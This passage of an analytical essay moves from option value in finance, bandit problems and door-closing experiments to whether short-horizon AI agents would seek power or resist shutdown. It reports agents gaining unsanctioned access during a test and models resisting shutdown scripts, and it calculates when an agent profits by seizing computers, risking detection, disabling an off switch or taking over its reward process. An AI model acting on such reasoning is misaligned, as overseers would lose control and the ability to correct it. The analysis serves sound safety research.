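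Boyle and Guthrie stress that a quick payback isn't always better, and that a slow project should still go ahead if its net value is high enough. They also point to surveys in which firms facing more economic uncertainty use the payback rule more, as one would expect if the rule protects the option to wait. But the firms may have other motives. Dobbs mentions that a strict payback limit can correct for managers' overoptimistic forecasts, or ration scarce money and managerial time.

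It is therefore hard to tell from a firm's hurdle rate how impatient it is. *The Irreversibility Premium*, which uses data on firms from 1980 to 2001, attributes part of the gap between the discount rates firms use for investment and the ordinary cost of capital to their reluctance to make commitments they can't undo. A firm that demands a 20% return may care a great deal about its income in ten years but not want to commit itself yet.

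A payback limit protects an option only if the firm can return to the project later. If a competitor will take the widget firm's site before next year, the six-year limit protects no option and costs the firm the 600 it could have gained by building now.

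## Do learners and people stop paying for options when little time is left?

The widget firm learns next year's price by waiting. Often, though, an agent can find out what something is worth only by trying it, and each trial uses a turn it could have spent on something familiar. Statisticians study this trade-off with the *multi-armed bandit*, an imaginary slot machine with several levers, or arms, that pay out at different rates. A player who doesn't know all the rates has to decide which arm to pull each time.

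Suppose a player chooses between two arms, and each pull gives a reward of either 1 or 0. The known arm gives 1 with probability 0.6. She knows nothing about the other arm, so she treats every probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a *uniform prior*). Her expected reward from pulling the unknown arm is therefore 0.5, which is 0.1 less than from the known arm. She gives up that 0.1 in return for the option of staying with the unknown arm if it does well.

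With one pull left, that option is worthless and she should pull the known arm. We can work backwards to find what she should do with three pulls left. A win on the unknown arm raises her estimate of its chance of winning from 1/2 to 2/3, and a loss lowers it to 1/3.

- If her first pull loses, she goes back to the known arm and expects 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 from the last two pulls.
- If it wins, she pulls the unknown arm again. After a second win she estimates its chance at 3/4 and stays. After a loss she estimates it at 1/2 and goes back to the known arm. The last two pulls are then worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 0.6 = 1.367.

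Trying the unknown arm first is therefore worth

0.5 + ½ × 1.367 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.783

which is slightly less than the 1.8 she would get from three pulls of the known arm. With four pulls left, the same calculation gives 2.433 for trying the unknown arm and 2.4 for ignoring it, so she should try it. The trial still costs 0.1, but the gain from learning rises from 0.083 to 0.133 because she has one more pull in which to use what she learns.

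She also has to start the trial at once, because if she uses the first of her four pulls on the known arm, the remaining three are too few to make the trial worthwhile.

The more pulls she has left, the better the known arm has to be for her to ignore the unknown one. With one pull left, she should ignore the unknown arm if the known one has a chance of reward above 0.5. This threshold rises to 0.556 with two pulls left, 0.591 with three, 0.616 with four and 0.652 with six.

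### One number for each arm

An agent that discounts and has no fixed last pull can use the *Gittins index*, named after the statistician John Gittins. The index of an arm is the sure payment per pull that would leave the agent indifferent between taking that payment forever and trying the arm, given that it can switch to the sure payment later. Edwards (2019), in *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits*, computes it with the formula

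V = max{m − λ + γ · E[V′], 0}

Here m is what the agent expects from the next pull, λ is the sure payment, and V is how much better the agent can do by starting with the arm than by taking the sure payment from now on. V′ is the same quantity after the next pull, when the agent knows a little more. If V is above zero, λ is too low for the agent to prefer the sure payment. Edwards finds the lowest λ at which V is zero by repeatedly halving the range of values to search.

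An agent choosing among many unknown arms earns the most, on average, by always pulling the arm with the highest index. This makes the problem much easier, because the agent can calculate each index without considering the other arms.

The table gives the index of an arm with a uniform prior. The value for γ = 0.75 comes from Gittins's 1979 paper, as reproduced in the glossary entry *Gittens Index* (2019), and the others follow from the formula above.

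| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Gittins index |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 pull | 0.500 |
| 0.5 | 2 pulls | 0.559 |
| 0.75 | 4 pulls | 0.621 |
| 0.9 | 10 pulls | 0.703 |
| 0.99 | 100 pulls | 0.870 |

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 should try the unknown arm even if a known arm pays 86% of the time, while an agent with a discount factor of 0.5 should ignore the unknown arm if the known one pays 56% of the time. For the known arm in the example, which pays 60% of the time, the break-even discount factor is about 0.68. That corresponds to an effective horizon of just over three pulls, close to the result for a player with a fixed number of pulls.

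The index also falls as the agent learns. At γ = 0.75, it starts at 0.621, drops to 0.576 after one win and one loss, and reaches 0.555 after two of each. The agent expects to win half the time in all three cases, but it has progressively less left to learn.

Scully and Terenin (2025) caution in *The Gittins Index* that the index perfectly solves only a limited range of problems. In the standard bandit problem, an arm changes only when the agent pulls it, and the discount factor is constant. Edwards points out that if there is a fixed last pull instead, each arm needs a separate index for every number of pulls remaining.

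### Do people explore less when they have fewer choices left?

To find out, Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, had people play the Horizon Task, a game in which a player chooses between two slot machines that pay between 1 and 100 points. One machine pays an average of 40 or 60 points, and the other's average is between 4 and 30 points higher or lower. Payouts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 8 points.

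The computer dictates the first four choices, which lets the researchers control how much the player knows about each machine. She then makes one free choice in short games and six in long games. In a short game, nothing she learns from her free choice can help her later. The researchers compare her first free choice in short and long games because at that point she has the same amount of information in both.

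The task measures two kinds of exploration. In some games, the player has seen one payout from one machine and three from the other. Choosing the machine she has seen less of, even when it looks slightly worse, is *directed exploration*. In other games, she has seen two payouts from each machine. If she then chooses the one with the lower average, the reason can't be that she has seen less of it, so the researchers call this *random exploration*.

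Some people like or dislike uncertain prospects whatever the horizon. *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*, a drug study that used the same task, accounts for this by using each person's behaviour in the one-choice games as a baseline.

Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, pooled data from several studies that used the task, including the original one. The 1,392 participants, aged 10 to 74, played 169,376 games. People gave more weight to information and made more variable choices with six choices left than with one. A simple model based on the average payouts, the amount of information and a preference for left or right correctly predicted 80.7% of first free choices in short games but 73.2% in long ones.

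The bandit calculation predicts the increase in directed exploration. The increase in random exploration is harder to explain this way, because a player who always chose the machine with the highest index would choose at random only to break a tie. Randomness may still be a sensible shortcut. It takes no calculation, it keeps a player from getting stuck with a machine that only looked better at first, and choosing the wrong machine does less harm if she can use what she learns from it.

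Choices that look random might follow a pattern that the model is too simple to capture. Luo and colleagues tested this with several kinds of neural network, which predicted 81.1% of choices in short games and 73.1% in long ones. These figures rose to 81.9% and 75.9% when the networks were also given the player's identity. Long games were harder to predict even in each participant's first game, so practice doesn't explain the difference. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the choices could still depend on something nobody measured, such as where the player was looking or whether she was bored.

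Within the long games, choices became more predictable as the end approached, which suggests that people explore less as their horizon shrinks. But even the sixth and last free choice was less predictable than the single free choice in a short game, although exploring could no longer help in either case. The difference may come from how the network made its predictions rather than from people exploring for too long. The network had to predict all six choices from the four dictated ones, without seeing the player's choices in between, so it had less of the relevant information by the last choice.

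Directed and random exploration seem to be partly separate. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected directed but not random exploration. *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports that how steeply people discount delayed rewards is likewise related only to directed exploration. Discounting is therefore not a good guide to everything someone does when exploring.

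Researchers have also used the Horizon Task to test language models. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) examines whether Centaur, a language model trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, could stand in for human participants. The paper measures how well Centaur predicts people's choices, and separately lets it play the game itself. A model could predict people's choices well from their earlier ones and still play quite differently. As its title suggests, the paper doesn't consider Centaur a substitute for human participants yet. Even if Centaur explored more in long games, that would not tell us much about whether it values options itself, since it could have learned the pattern from the people it was trained to imitate.

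### Doors that close

In the Horizon Task, both machines remain available until the end of the game. Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, studied what people do when they can lose an option by neglecting it. A player sees three doors on a screen and clicks on one to enter a room. Each click in the room pays her a random amount, usually a few cents. She can click on another door to change rooms, but that click pays nothing. In most of the experiments she has 100 clicks.

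In one version of the game, the doors always stay open. In the other, every click shrinks the doors to the rooms she isn't in by 1/15 of their original width. Clicking on a shrunken door restores it to full size, but a door she neglects for 15 clicks disappears for good.

Under these rules, a player who prefers one room can keep a second door open by going there and back once every 15 clicks. The round trip takes two clicks that pay nothing, so the holding cost is about 13% of her earnings. Keeping all three doors open takes three clicks in every 15, or 20% of her earnings.

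In the first experiment, with 157 participants, all three rooms paid an average of 3¢ per click, but the players didn't know this. They changed rooms 7.5 times on average when the doors stayed open and 16.7 times when the doors could disappear. Staying in one room would have earned the most. Players earned 8% less than that when the doors stayed open and 14% less when they could disappear, or 11% less overall. Shin and Ariely don't treat these losses as proof of a mistake, because the players had to try different rooms to find out whether one was better.

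Players changed rooms less often towards the end of the game. They may have been responding to the shorter horizon, but they had also learned more about the rooms by then, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. (The Horizon Task can, because it keeps the amount of information the same.) Even during the last ten clicks, players whose doors could disappear changed rooms 1.27 times on average, compared with 0.75 times for the others.

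In the second experiment, some of the 105 participants practised first, and others learned from the instructions that all three rooms paid the same on average. If players kept doors open only to learn about the rooms, the threat of losing a door should have mattered less to these participants. They changed rooms less often overall, but Shin and Ariely found no sign that the threat had less effect on them.

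Some of the players' visits were also hard to explain as learning. They went to another room, clicked once and came straight back, which cost them two clicks' pay for a single new payout. Players did this 0.36 times per game when doors could disappear and 0.07 times when they couldn't. Players first gave up on a room for good at about click 27 of 50 when doors could disappear, compared with click 10 when all the doors stayed open.

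Changing rooms already lost players a click's pay, but they might not have noticed, so in the third experiment Shin and Ariely charged some of the 86 participants an extra 3¢ per change. The fee reduced the number of changes from 10.8 to 6.7, but players still changed rooms much more often if doors could disappear. Shin and Ariely say the fee doubled the cost of a change, but they also list the average payment in this experiment as 10¢ per click. If that is right, the fee raised the cost by only 30%, and the experiment would be a weaker test than they suggest.

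### Flexibility or fear of loss?

Someone might pay to stop a door from disappearing because she wants to be able to use the room later, or simply because she dislikes losing something. In the fourth experiment, Shin and Ariely tried to separate these motives by letting some players bring back a door after it had disappeared. This was free for one group, cost 6¢ for another and cost 30¢ for a third.

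If it costs nothing to bring a door back, a player loses no flexibility when it disappears, so she has no reason to give up pay to keep it open. A player who wanted only flexibility would therefore change rooms about as often as someone whose doors never disappeared. The rooms in this experiment paid 2.5¢, 3¢ and 3.5¢ on average, so players also had a reason to settle on one of them.

| Version of the game | Average number of room changes |
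|---|---|
| Doors stay open | 6.1 |
| Doors disappear for good | 12.8 |
| Players can bring doors back for free | 10.4 |
| Players can bring doors back for 6¢ | 13.0 |
| Players can bring doors back for 30¢ | 12.1 |

Players who could bring doors back for free changed rooms significantly more often than those whose doors stayed open. The price of bringing a door back made no clear difference. Shin and Ariely conclude that, at least in this game, an aversion to loss matters more than a wish for flexibility.

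The result is good evidence that players paid for something other than option value, but weaker evidence that flexibility played no part. Only 91 people were split among five versions of the game, and the average for players who could bring doors back for free fell between the averages for doors that stayed open and doors that disappeared for good. The difference between 10.4 and 12.8 could be due to chance or to a modest effect of flexibility that the experiment was too small to detect. Some players may also not have fully understood that they could recover a lost door for free until they had lost one.

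In this experiment, a player who moves from the 3¢ room to the 3.5¢ room gives up one click's pay and then gains half a cent per click, so the payback period is six clicks. With fewer than six clicks left, she should stay, even if she is certain the other room pays more.

### Were the players so irrational?

Later researchers suspected that the original game made people look more foolish than they are. In most of Shin and Ariely's experiments the rooms were equally good, which is unusual in real life, so players could only lose by continuing to look for a better one.

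Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009), in *When to Walk Away*, gave 32 people a game with nine doors and 300 clicks. In half of the games, all the rooms averaged 3 points. In the other half, three rooms averaged 1 point, three averaged 3 and three averaged 5. Keeping all nine doors open would have used nine of every 15 clicks, reducing a player's earnings by 60%.

When the rooms differed, people found the better ones, let most of the others go, and finished with one to three doors. When the rooms were equally good, they finished with four to six. If the doors could also disappear, people still changed rooms about four times in the last ten clicks, when keeping doors open made no sense. So people can give up options when they can see they have something better. They have more trouble when the options look alike, even though giving one up then does the least harm.

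Only eight people played each version of the game, and they behaved very differently from one another. For example, when the rooms were equal and the doors stayed open, six soon settled on a room and the other two kept exploring for all 300 clicks. The averages therefore describe few individual players well.

Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, argue that the value of a spare option depends on whether the one you are using gets worse or better with use. A patch of berries runs out as an animal eats from it, so the animal will need another patch. Friendships and skills tend to improve with time spent on them, so keeping several going may prevent any of them from becoming very good. If people are used to resources that run out, they may be reluctant to give up an option because keeping alternatives usually serves them well.

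To test this, they had 63 students play a similar game in three imaginary casinos, with 100 clicks in each. The students heard rumours that the machines in one casino paid more the longer a player stayed, that those in another paid less, and that those in the third didn't change. In fact, how long a player stayed didn't affect payouts in any casino. Each casino had one room that was better than the other two.

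In the casino with supposedly stable payouts, students changed rooms 5.5 times when the doors stayed open and 8.9 times when doors could disappear. This confirms Shin and Ariely's basic finding. The threat of losing a door had the largest effect when students expected payouts to fall. When they expected payouts to rise, they changed rooms less, but the threat still had some effect.

This shows that people adjust how many options they keep to what they believe about their surroundings, but not that they keep the right number. In the casino with supposedly stable payouts, the students had no reason to expect their room to get worse, yet they still changed rooms more often if doors could disappear. Some of these extra visits may have been sensible, because a player who doesn't yet know which room is best has more to lose when a door closes. But across the three casinos, the extra visits didn't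 help students find better rooms, since their average payout per paid click was about the same whether or not doors could disappear. At the same payout per click, changing rooms 8.9 times instead of 5.5 times costs a player about 3.6% of her total.

### Paying to wait

In the door games, players pay too much to keep options that they already have. Experiments on whether people will buy an option to wait often find the opposite. *To Wait or Not to Wait?* (2020) reviews several of these. In one, participants valued options at less than their theoretical price, and in another, 114 students tended to invest earlier than is optimal under the theory of waiting to invest. In a third, though, participants gradually learned to wait over many rounds, and by the end they invested at about the right time.

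The paper also reports a new experiment with 185 students at the University of Trento. Each student earned 100 units of experimental money, worth €10, by moving sliders on a screen. Students could invest the money at once in a project with even odds of success, or try to buy an option to wait and invest only if the project succeeded. To buy the option, a student named the highest price she would pay, up to 30 units. If she named at least 20, she got the option for 20.

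The experiment independently varied the project's profit if it succeeded and how long students had to wait to learn the outcome. The profit was 62 in the low-value version and 98 in the high-value version. The wait was either 20 or 60 minutes in the laboratory, where students did other tasks and, if they finished early, watched a nature documentary.

By the paper's calculation, all the students should have bought the option. Investing at once had an expected net value of 3, while buying the option was worth 8 in the low-value version and 20 in the high-value one. But only 39.5% of students got it. Another 39.5% wanted it but named a price below 20, and 21% chose to invest at once.

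| | Share of students who obtained the option |
|---|---|
| Low option value | 29% |
| High option value | 49% |
| 20-minute wait | 47% |
| 60-minute wait | 32% |

More students obtained the option when it was worth more, as the theory predicts. The effect of the longer wait is only borderline statistically significant, and it is odd because even a very impatient student had no reason to value the option less when the wait was longer. Students learned the outcome after the same wait whether or not they had bought the option, and they received their money at the end of the session either way. The difference also appeared only in the low-value version. Perhaps the thought of an hour in the laboratory made students value the whole project less, or just distracted them from the comparison.

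It is also not clear that the students who didn't buy the option made a mistake. The paper discounts the outcomes by 10% a year over an imaginary wait of one or two years, but the students were paid the same day. Without discounting, investing at once in the low-value version is worth about 14 on average, while buying the option for 20 is worth 11, so a student who cared only about her average earnings should have invested at once. In the high-value version, investing at once is worth about 26 and buying the option about 29, so she should have bought it. The headline figure may therefore overstate how far the students were from the best choice, though a student who disliked risk would have had more reason to buy the option in both versions.

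People seem too attached to options in the door games and too careless about them in the waiting experiments. This may be because a player in the door game already has three doors and watches two of them shrink, while an investor in the waiting experiments has to spend money to get an option she has never had. If people mainly dislike losing things, they will pay more to keep an option than to acquire the same one, even though its option value is the same in both cases.

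A theory of optimal choice correctly predicts that people will explore less when they have fewer choices left. It doesn't reliably predict when they will stop, because many keep paying to hold an option open after it is no longer useful to them.

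## Does a short horizon remove an AI system's reason to gain power?

Some writers on AI risk hope that artificial agents, unlike the players in the door games, won't give up rewards to keep options that they have too little time to use. An agent that counts only the near future should have little reason to gain power that it could use only later. Power here means anything that widens what an agent can achieve, such as money, computing capacity, access to other people's systems or protection from shutdown.

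The argument has three premises:

1. Gaining power takes effort and carries a risk of detection.
2. The benefits of power come late.
3. A system with a short horizon gives late benefits little or no weight.

If all of these are true, a short-horizon system loses by seeking power, and the same break-even calculation applies as for any other option. Such a system gives late benefits little weight almost by definition. But how much effort it takes to gain power, and how late the benefits come, depend on the system's abilities and its environment.

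### Who thinks a short horizon would help?

In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers short-term, or *myopic*, goals as one way to make highly capable AI systems safer. The systems he has in mind make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. An agent with long-term goals has more time to gain and use power that people haven't given it, and it can more easily justify a temporary sacrifice, such as behaving well so that its developers will deploy it. A myopic agent is "on a much tighter schedule", so it has weaker reasons to deceive people or gather resources when the benefits would come only in the long run. It is also more likely to give up power once it has finished using it.

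Carlsmith concludes only that myopia might well help. He expects people to want agents with long-term goals anyway, to run factories and companies or manage scientific experiments. He thinks it may be hard to ensure that a trained system is myopic, and he warns that a very capable system could do a lot of harm in a short time.

In a later report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, Carlsmith says he thinks much AI safety research doesn't need systems with long-term goals. A system can write a research paper, run a short experiment or look for bugs in a program without caring about next year, and people can think about the long-term effects of its work themselves.

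He also considers tasks that take a long time and that people couldn't manage alone. Suppose someone wants to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI system proposes a plan and then suggests each next step as circumstances change. Its only goal is for her to reward each proposal when she sees it. If she can recognise a good proposal, even one she could never have thought of, the system's best way to earn reward is to suggest steps that lead towards the billion. It therefore helps her with a long-term plan without having a long-term goal itself. If she is easy to fool, Carlsmith expects the system to give her plans that look good but don't work, rather than plans for an AI takeover.

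This example assumes the system isn't powerful enough to seize control of the reward process. If it could do that before her next decision, it would have a reason to, even if it gave no weight to anything that happened afterwards.

Carlsmith accepts several other worries as fair. People may be unable to check plans for the hardest tasks, or to build a system with only short-term goals. Someone could fairly easily turn such a system into a dangerous long-term planner, and developers may get better results by training long-term planners directly. These are mostly doubts about whether short-horizon systems would be good enough, or would actually have short horizons. They don't settle whether a system with a short horizon would have a reason to gain power.

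In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, Barak and Edelman use "short-term" in a different sense, for the goals of people whose products others can judge on their own merits, such as software developers, architects and artists. They say leaders of companies and countries have long-term goals, because nobody can confidently judge a strategy until the leader has carried it out. They expect most of AI's power to come from short-term systems, which they say "cannot by design have any long-term goals", such as taking over the world. They accept that short-term systems can be risky in other ways.

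Barak and Edelman also doubt that a long-term AI system would have a large advantage over people who have short-term AI to help them. For example, a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers might be able to compete with a firm run entirely by AI. Distant events depend on so many unpredictable people that, beyond some point, more intelligence hardly improves a forecast. They cite data on Swedish men in which the heads of firms with at least 250 employees earned three times as much as doctors but had scored lower on the army's cognitive tests. This suggests that running a large firm takes more than intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about systems whose abilities lie far outside the range of those men.

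Unpredictability is a reason not to rely on an elaborate long-term plan, but it also makes money and access more valuable to an agent that cares about what happens in ten years, because they keep its options open. So the argument that an AI system has no reason to gain power still depends on the system having a short horizon.

A task that is short-term in Barak and Edelman's sense can also take thousands of steps. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train language-model agents on tasks with many turns, so Barak and Edelman's remark that its success was very limited outside games and simple settings is out of date. An agent whose only goal is to deliver one piece of software may still benefit from getting extra access on the first day of the project.

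### When power pays within the task

Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 earns 1 per step from its task, starting now and continuing for ever. Its work is worth 10. It could instead stop working for a while to gain control of more computers, and then earn 2 per step. (The figures in this example and those that follow are made up.)

| Plan | Value at γ = 0.9 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep working | 10 | 100 |
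| Gain control in 3 steps, then earn double | 14.6 | 194 |
| Gain control in 30 steps, then earn double | 0.8 | 148 |

With γ = 0.99, the agent should go after the computers whether that takes three steps or thirty. With γ = 0.9, it should do so if that takes three steps but not if it takes thirty. At thirty steps, it should keep working even if the computers would multiply its income by twenty. If they would only double its income, it should go after them if that takes six steps or fewer.

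The risk of detection doesn't necessarily change this. If the agent's overseers might catch it at the end of the three steps and stop it from earning anything more, the attempt is still worthwhile at γ = 0.9 as long as the chance of being caught is below 31%.

An AI system can have a reason to gain power even if its horizon ends with the task. Suppose an agent has 50 steps left, counts them all equally and cares about nothing afterwards. It earns 1 per step by working, or 2 per step once it controls the computers. It would earn 50 by working throughout, 94 if it first spent three steps gaining control, and 40 if it spent thirty. Gaining control increases its total if that takes fewer than 25 steps.

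The number of steps depends mostly on the agent's ability. Two systems may care equally little about next year, but if one needs a month to get into a server and the other needs a minute, that indifference makes only the slower one safe to leave near the server. Carlsmith makes this point more generally: a timespan may stop being short enough to be safe when what a system can do in it changes. So a developer who finds that a given horizon keeps one model safe can't assume it will do the same for the next.

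In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. So AI agents have sought unsanctioned access during a task, but this doesn't show that they wanted options for their own sake, or how far ahead they cared about outcomes.

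### How much can a fast system do before its horizon?

If designers set an agent's horizon in hours or days rather than in steps, a faster agent can do more before it ends.

Suppose an agent discounts by a factor of 0.9 per hour and needs 3,000 actions to gain access to something useful. At one action a minute, this takes 50 hours, and the payoff is discounted to 0.5% of its full value. At one action a second, it takes 50 minutes, and the payoff keeps 92% of its value. Acting faster can therefore make a nearly worthless plan attractive to the agent, even though its discount rate hasn't changed.

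Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most a few hundred times a second, with computer chips, which can run at about two billion cycles a second. A single decision may take a vast number of cycles, so this difference doesn't mean that an AI system will plan ten million times faster than a person. A fast agent also still has to wait for a delivery, a building permit or a reply from a person. A short horizon in calendar time is therefore likely to be a better safeguard against an agent building factories than against it copying passwords.

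Carlsmith also mentions that an AI system might find ways to stop and start its internal clock. If the system's goal refers to that clock, tampering with it could bring distant rewards within the horizon.

### Punishment that comes too late

The risk of detection discourages an agent only if it cares about what happens afterwards. Barak and Edelman distinguish three ways of dealing with bad behaviour. *Prevention* makes it impossible or difficult, as a lock does. *Deterrence* makes the consequences outweigh the benefits. *Alignment* gives the agent values that don't lead it to misbehave. They think AI safety researchers have concentrated on alignment and been too quick to assume that prevention and deterrence won't work.

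Carlsmith also thinks deterrence has a role. He compares an AI system to Bob, a contractor who wants money for himself. Bob's employer pays him for his work and doesn't let him use the company's bank account, and the law gives him a reason not to steal. An AI system might likewise refrain from lying if it knew that people would find out and that being caught would set back its goals.

However, discounting implies that a short horizon weakens deterrence. Suppose an agent can gain 1 at once by breaking a rule, with an even chance that its overseers will later impose a penalty of 100. If the penalty comes after 50 steps, the expected discounted penalty is 30 for an agent with γ = 0.99 but only 0.26 for an agent with γ = 0.9, so only the more impatient agent gains by breaking the rule. To deter that agent, the overseers would have to impose the penalty within 37 steps.

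The threat of shutdown is also limited by how much the agent values its future. If an agent earns 1 per step, its future after the present step is worth 99 at γ = 0.99, 9 at γ = 0.9 and 1 at γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.5, the agent should take an extra 2 now even if overseers are certain to shut it down immediately afterwards.

A short horizon weakens the threat of late punishment but makes a good lock more effective. If a lock takes thirty steps to break, the delay deters an impatient agent more than a patient one. People who rely on a system's short horizon should therefore put more effort into blocking access and detecting misuse quickly than into threatening consequences later.

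A patient agent can also get around deterrence by waiting until it can break the rule undetected. That takes the kind of long-term strategy Carlsmith worries about most. An impatient agent is more likely to break the rule early, when its overseers may still be able to repair the damage.

### Why might a short-sighted agent resist shutdown?

If an agent earns reward for as long as it keeps running, shutting it down makes it lose reward from the next step on. Suppose it earns 1 for each maths problem it solves and has ten problems left after the present one, but someone wants to turn it off before it reaches them. Those ten problems are worth 5.9 to it at γ = 0.9, about 1 at γ = 0.5, and nothing only at γ = 0. It should give up to that much reward to keep running.

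An agent that earns its whole reward from its present answer gains no reward by staying on afterward. Carlsmith suggests treating the system that proposes business plans as a succession of separate agents, each concerned only with its own moment. None of them gains anything by keeping its successor running. Whether a short-horizon agent resists shutdown therefore depends on whether its horizon includes any reward after the present step.

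The answer also depends on how soon the shutdown will happen. If an agent with γ = 0.9 could earn a reward of 1 per step forever, preventing a shutdown right after the present step is worth 9 to it. Preventing a shutdown thirty steps later is worth only 0.38 now, so the agent shouldn't give up a reward of 1 now to disable an off switch that someone will use then. But if it can still disable the switch just before the shutdown, it should be willing to give up as much as 9 at that point. An overseer of such a system should therefore install the off switch long before she needs it and make it hard to disable at the last moment.

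*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) discusses a theorem by Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone or make someone more or less likely to press it. Under Thornley's assumptions, if the agent prefers what it expects with the button unpressed to what it expects with the button pressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause the press.

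One assumption is that the agent cares only about results and doesn't mind having interfered with the button. It then gives up nothing by interfering, so even the slightest preference for staying on is enough reason to do it. An agent with γ = 0.5 that expects one more reward has such a preference. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, adds that Thornley's theorems cover agents that interfere even when they have to give something up, and that patience can strengthen the incentive to interfere. This fits the figures above, in which the more patient agent should give up more to keep running.

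Some experimental evidence suggests that models resist shutdown within a single task. Thorstad describes a study in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. They counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time. When the researchers told the models to comply with shutdown requests, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at DeepMind later found that resistance disappeared in three leading models when the researchers explained that continuing to request the next task was how to shut down.

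Thorstad thinks these results are weak evidence about whether an AI system would resist shutdown in a catastrophe. The models had a task to complete and no reason to believe that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. For the same reason, a long horizon isn't needed to explain the results. A model might behave this way if it cared only about finishing its list of problems, or if it put the instruction to solve them ahead of the warning without weighing any future reward.

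### What can an observer predict from power alone?

Even without a short horizon, it isn't always clear which of two choices gives an agent more power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney represents an agent's choices as a tree whose branches end in outcomes. The agent has more power on a branch if it can bring about a wider range of probabilities for those outcomes. Tarsney assigns the agent random preferences among the outcomes to represent an observer who doesn't know its goals.

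If one branch offers everything another does and more, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose it. If the branch extends the agent's control in every direction, the agent is virtually certain to choose it, and will even take a small risk to get it. But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no ranking of options by power can cover all of these choices and still predict which options agents with unknown goals are more likely to pick.

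His proof uses a choice between avoiding one outcome and promoting one. With ten outcomes, it works like this:

- On one branch, the agent can rule out any one outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely.
- On the other, it can give any one outcome a chance of 1/4, and each of the others then has a chance of 1/12.

An agent that values nine outcomes at 1 and the last at 0 expects a value of 1 on the first branch and 0.92 on the second. An agent that values only one outcome expects 0.11 on the first branch and 0.25 on the second. An observer can't say which branch most agents would choose without knowing which kind of goal is more common.

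Tarsney's model has no discounting, but we can infer how it would apply by treating each outcome as a whole history, including when things happen. A branch then extends an agent's control in every direction only if it increases control over both the near and the distant future. Power that takes thirty unrewarded steps to acquire can't do that, because the agent has to give up whatever it could have had during those steps. A ranking by power may therefore not settle this trade-off. An observer who knows that the agent has a short horizon can conclude more, since two histories that differ only in the distant future must be worth almost the same to the agent.

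Tarsney thinks power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, where *absolute power* is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Most agents would find this tempting unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or already expected to do very well without it. He expects power to predict much less in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people can't hope to come close to absolute power.

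A short horizon gives an AI system less reason to seek absolute power over the world if gaining it would take years. But an agent that counts only the next few steps needs far less power to control everything it cares about. If its goal is reward, it would only need to take over the process that issues the reward for those steps. Carlsmith set this possibility aside in the example of the billion dollars.

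### Would the agent pursue the power that helps it?

Gallow wouldn't try to become a billionaire because it would take too long and probably fail. In his paper on instrumental convergence, Thorstad adds that an agent might not pursue power that would help it because it also values other things. He wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow, even if he could get away with it, because he values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He adds that fears of catastrophe need a stronger claim, which he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Under this claim, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue something, such as power, so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

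Thorstad doesn't discuss what a short horizon would change, but his distinction between what would help an agent and what it will pursue applies here. If power comes too slowly to help with anything within the agent's horizon, the agent has no reason to seek it, even if it has no moral objection to doing so. Power that comes quickly enough would help, but whether the agent pursues it depends on what else it values.

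A short horizon also limits how much power is worth having. An agent that wants to finish a task by this evening may need access to one server, but it gains little from keeping control of the world after that. A short horizon therefore weakens the motive for lasting domination more than the motive for a brief intrusion. But even a brief intrusion could do harm that continues past the agent's horizon.

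That is a problem for another of Thorstad's arguments. Thorstad points out in the paper on shutdown that a catastrophe would badly hinder many final goals, including human welfare and the satisfaction of human preferences. An agent with such goals would therefore have a reason to accept shutdown if its actions were leading to catastrophe. But a short-horizon agent cares little about a catastrophe that comes late. With γ = 0.9, a loss of a million units 200 steps from now counts for less than a thousandth of a unit today. The agent may care about human welfare and still accept that loss for a trivial immediate gain, because it gives so little weight to welfare that far ahead.

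Discounting doesn't weaken an objection to the act itself. If an agent counts breaking into a server as bad at the moment it does so, the objection doesn't depend on later consequences. Carlsmith suggests that safety training may push models towards long-term goals. For example, a developer may want its model to refuse to help a user build a bomb, even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. A model with a short horizon could also refuse, but only if it objected to helping with the bomb rather than to the explosion.

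## Can an AI system be given a short horizon, and does it keep it?

Carlsmith doubted that developers could easily make sure a trained system is short-sighted. The question is also confusing because people who work on AI use "horizon" for at least four different things:

- the discount factor in training, which sets how much credit an action gets for later rewards
- the length of a training episode, which is one run of a task, from its start until the environment resets
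- how far ahead the trained system's own goals reach when it acts
- the length of task that the system can complete.

A developer chooses the discount factor and the episode length, but she can only influence how far ahead the system's goals extend, and she cannot directly check this afterwards.

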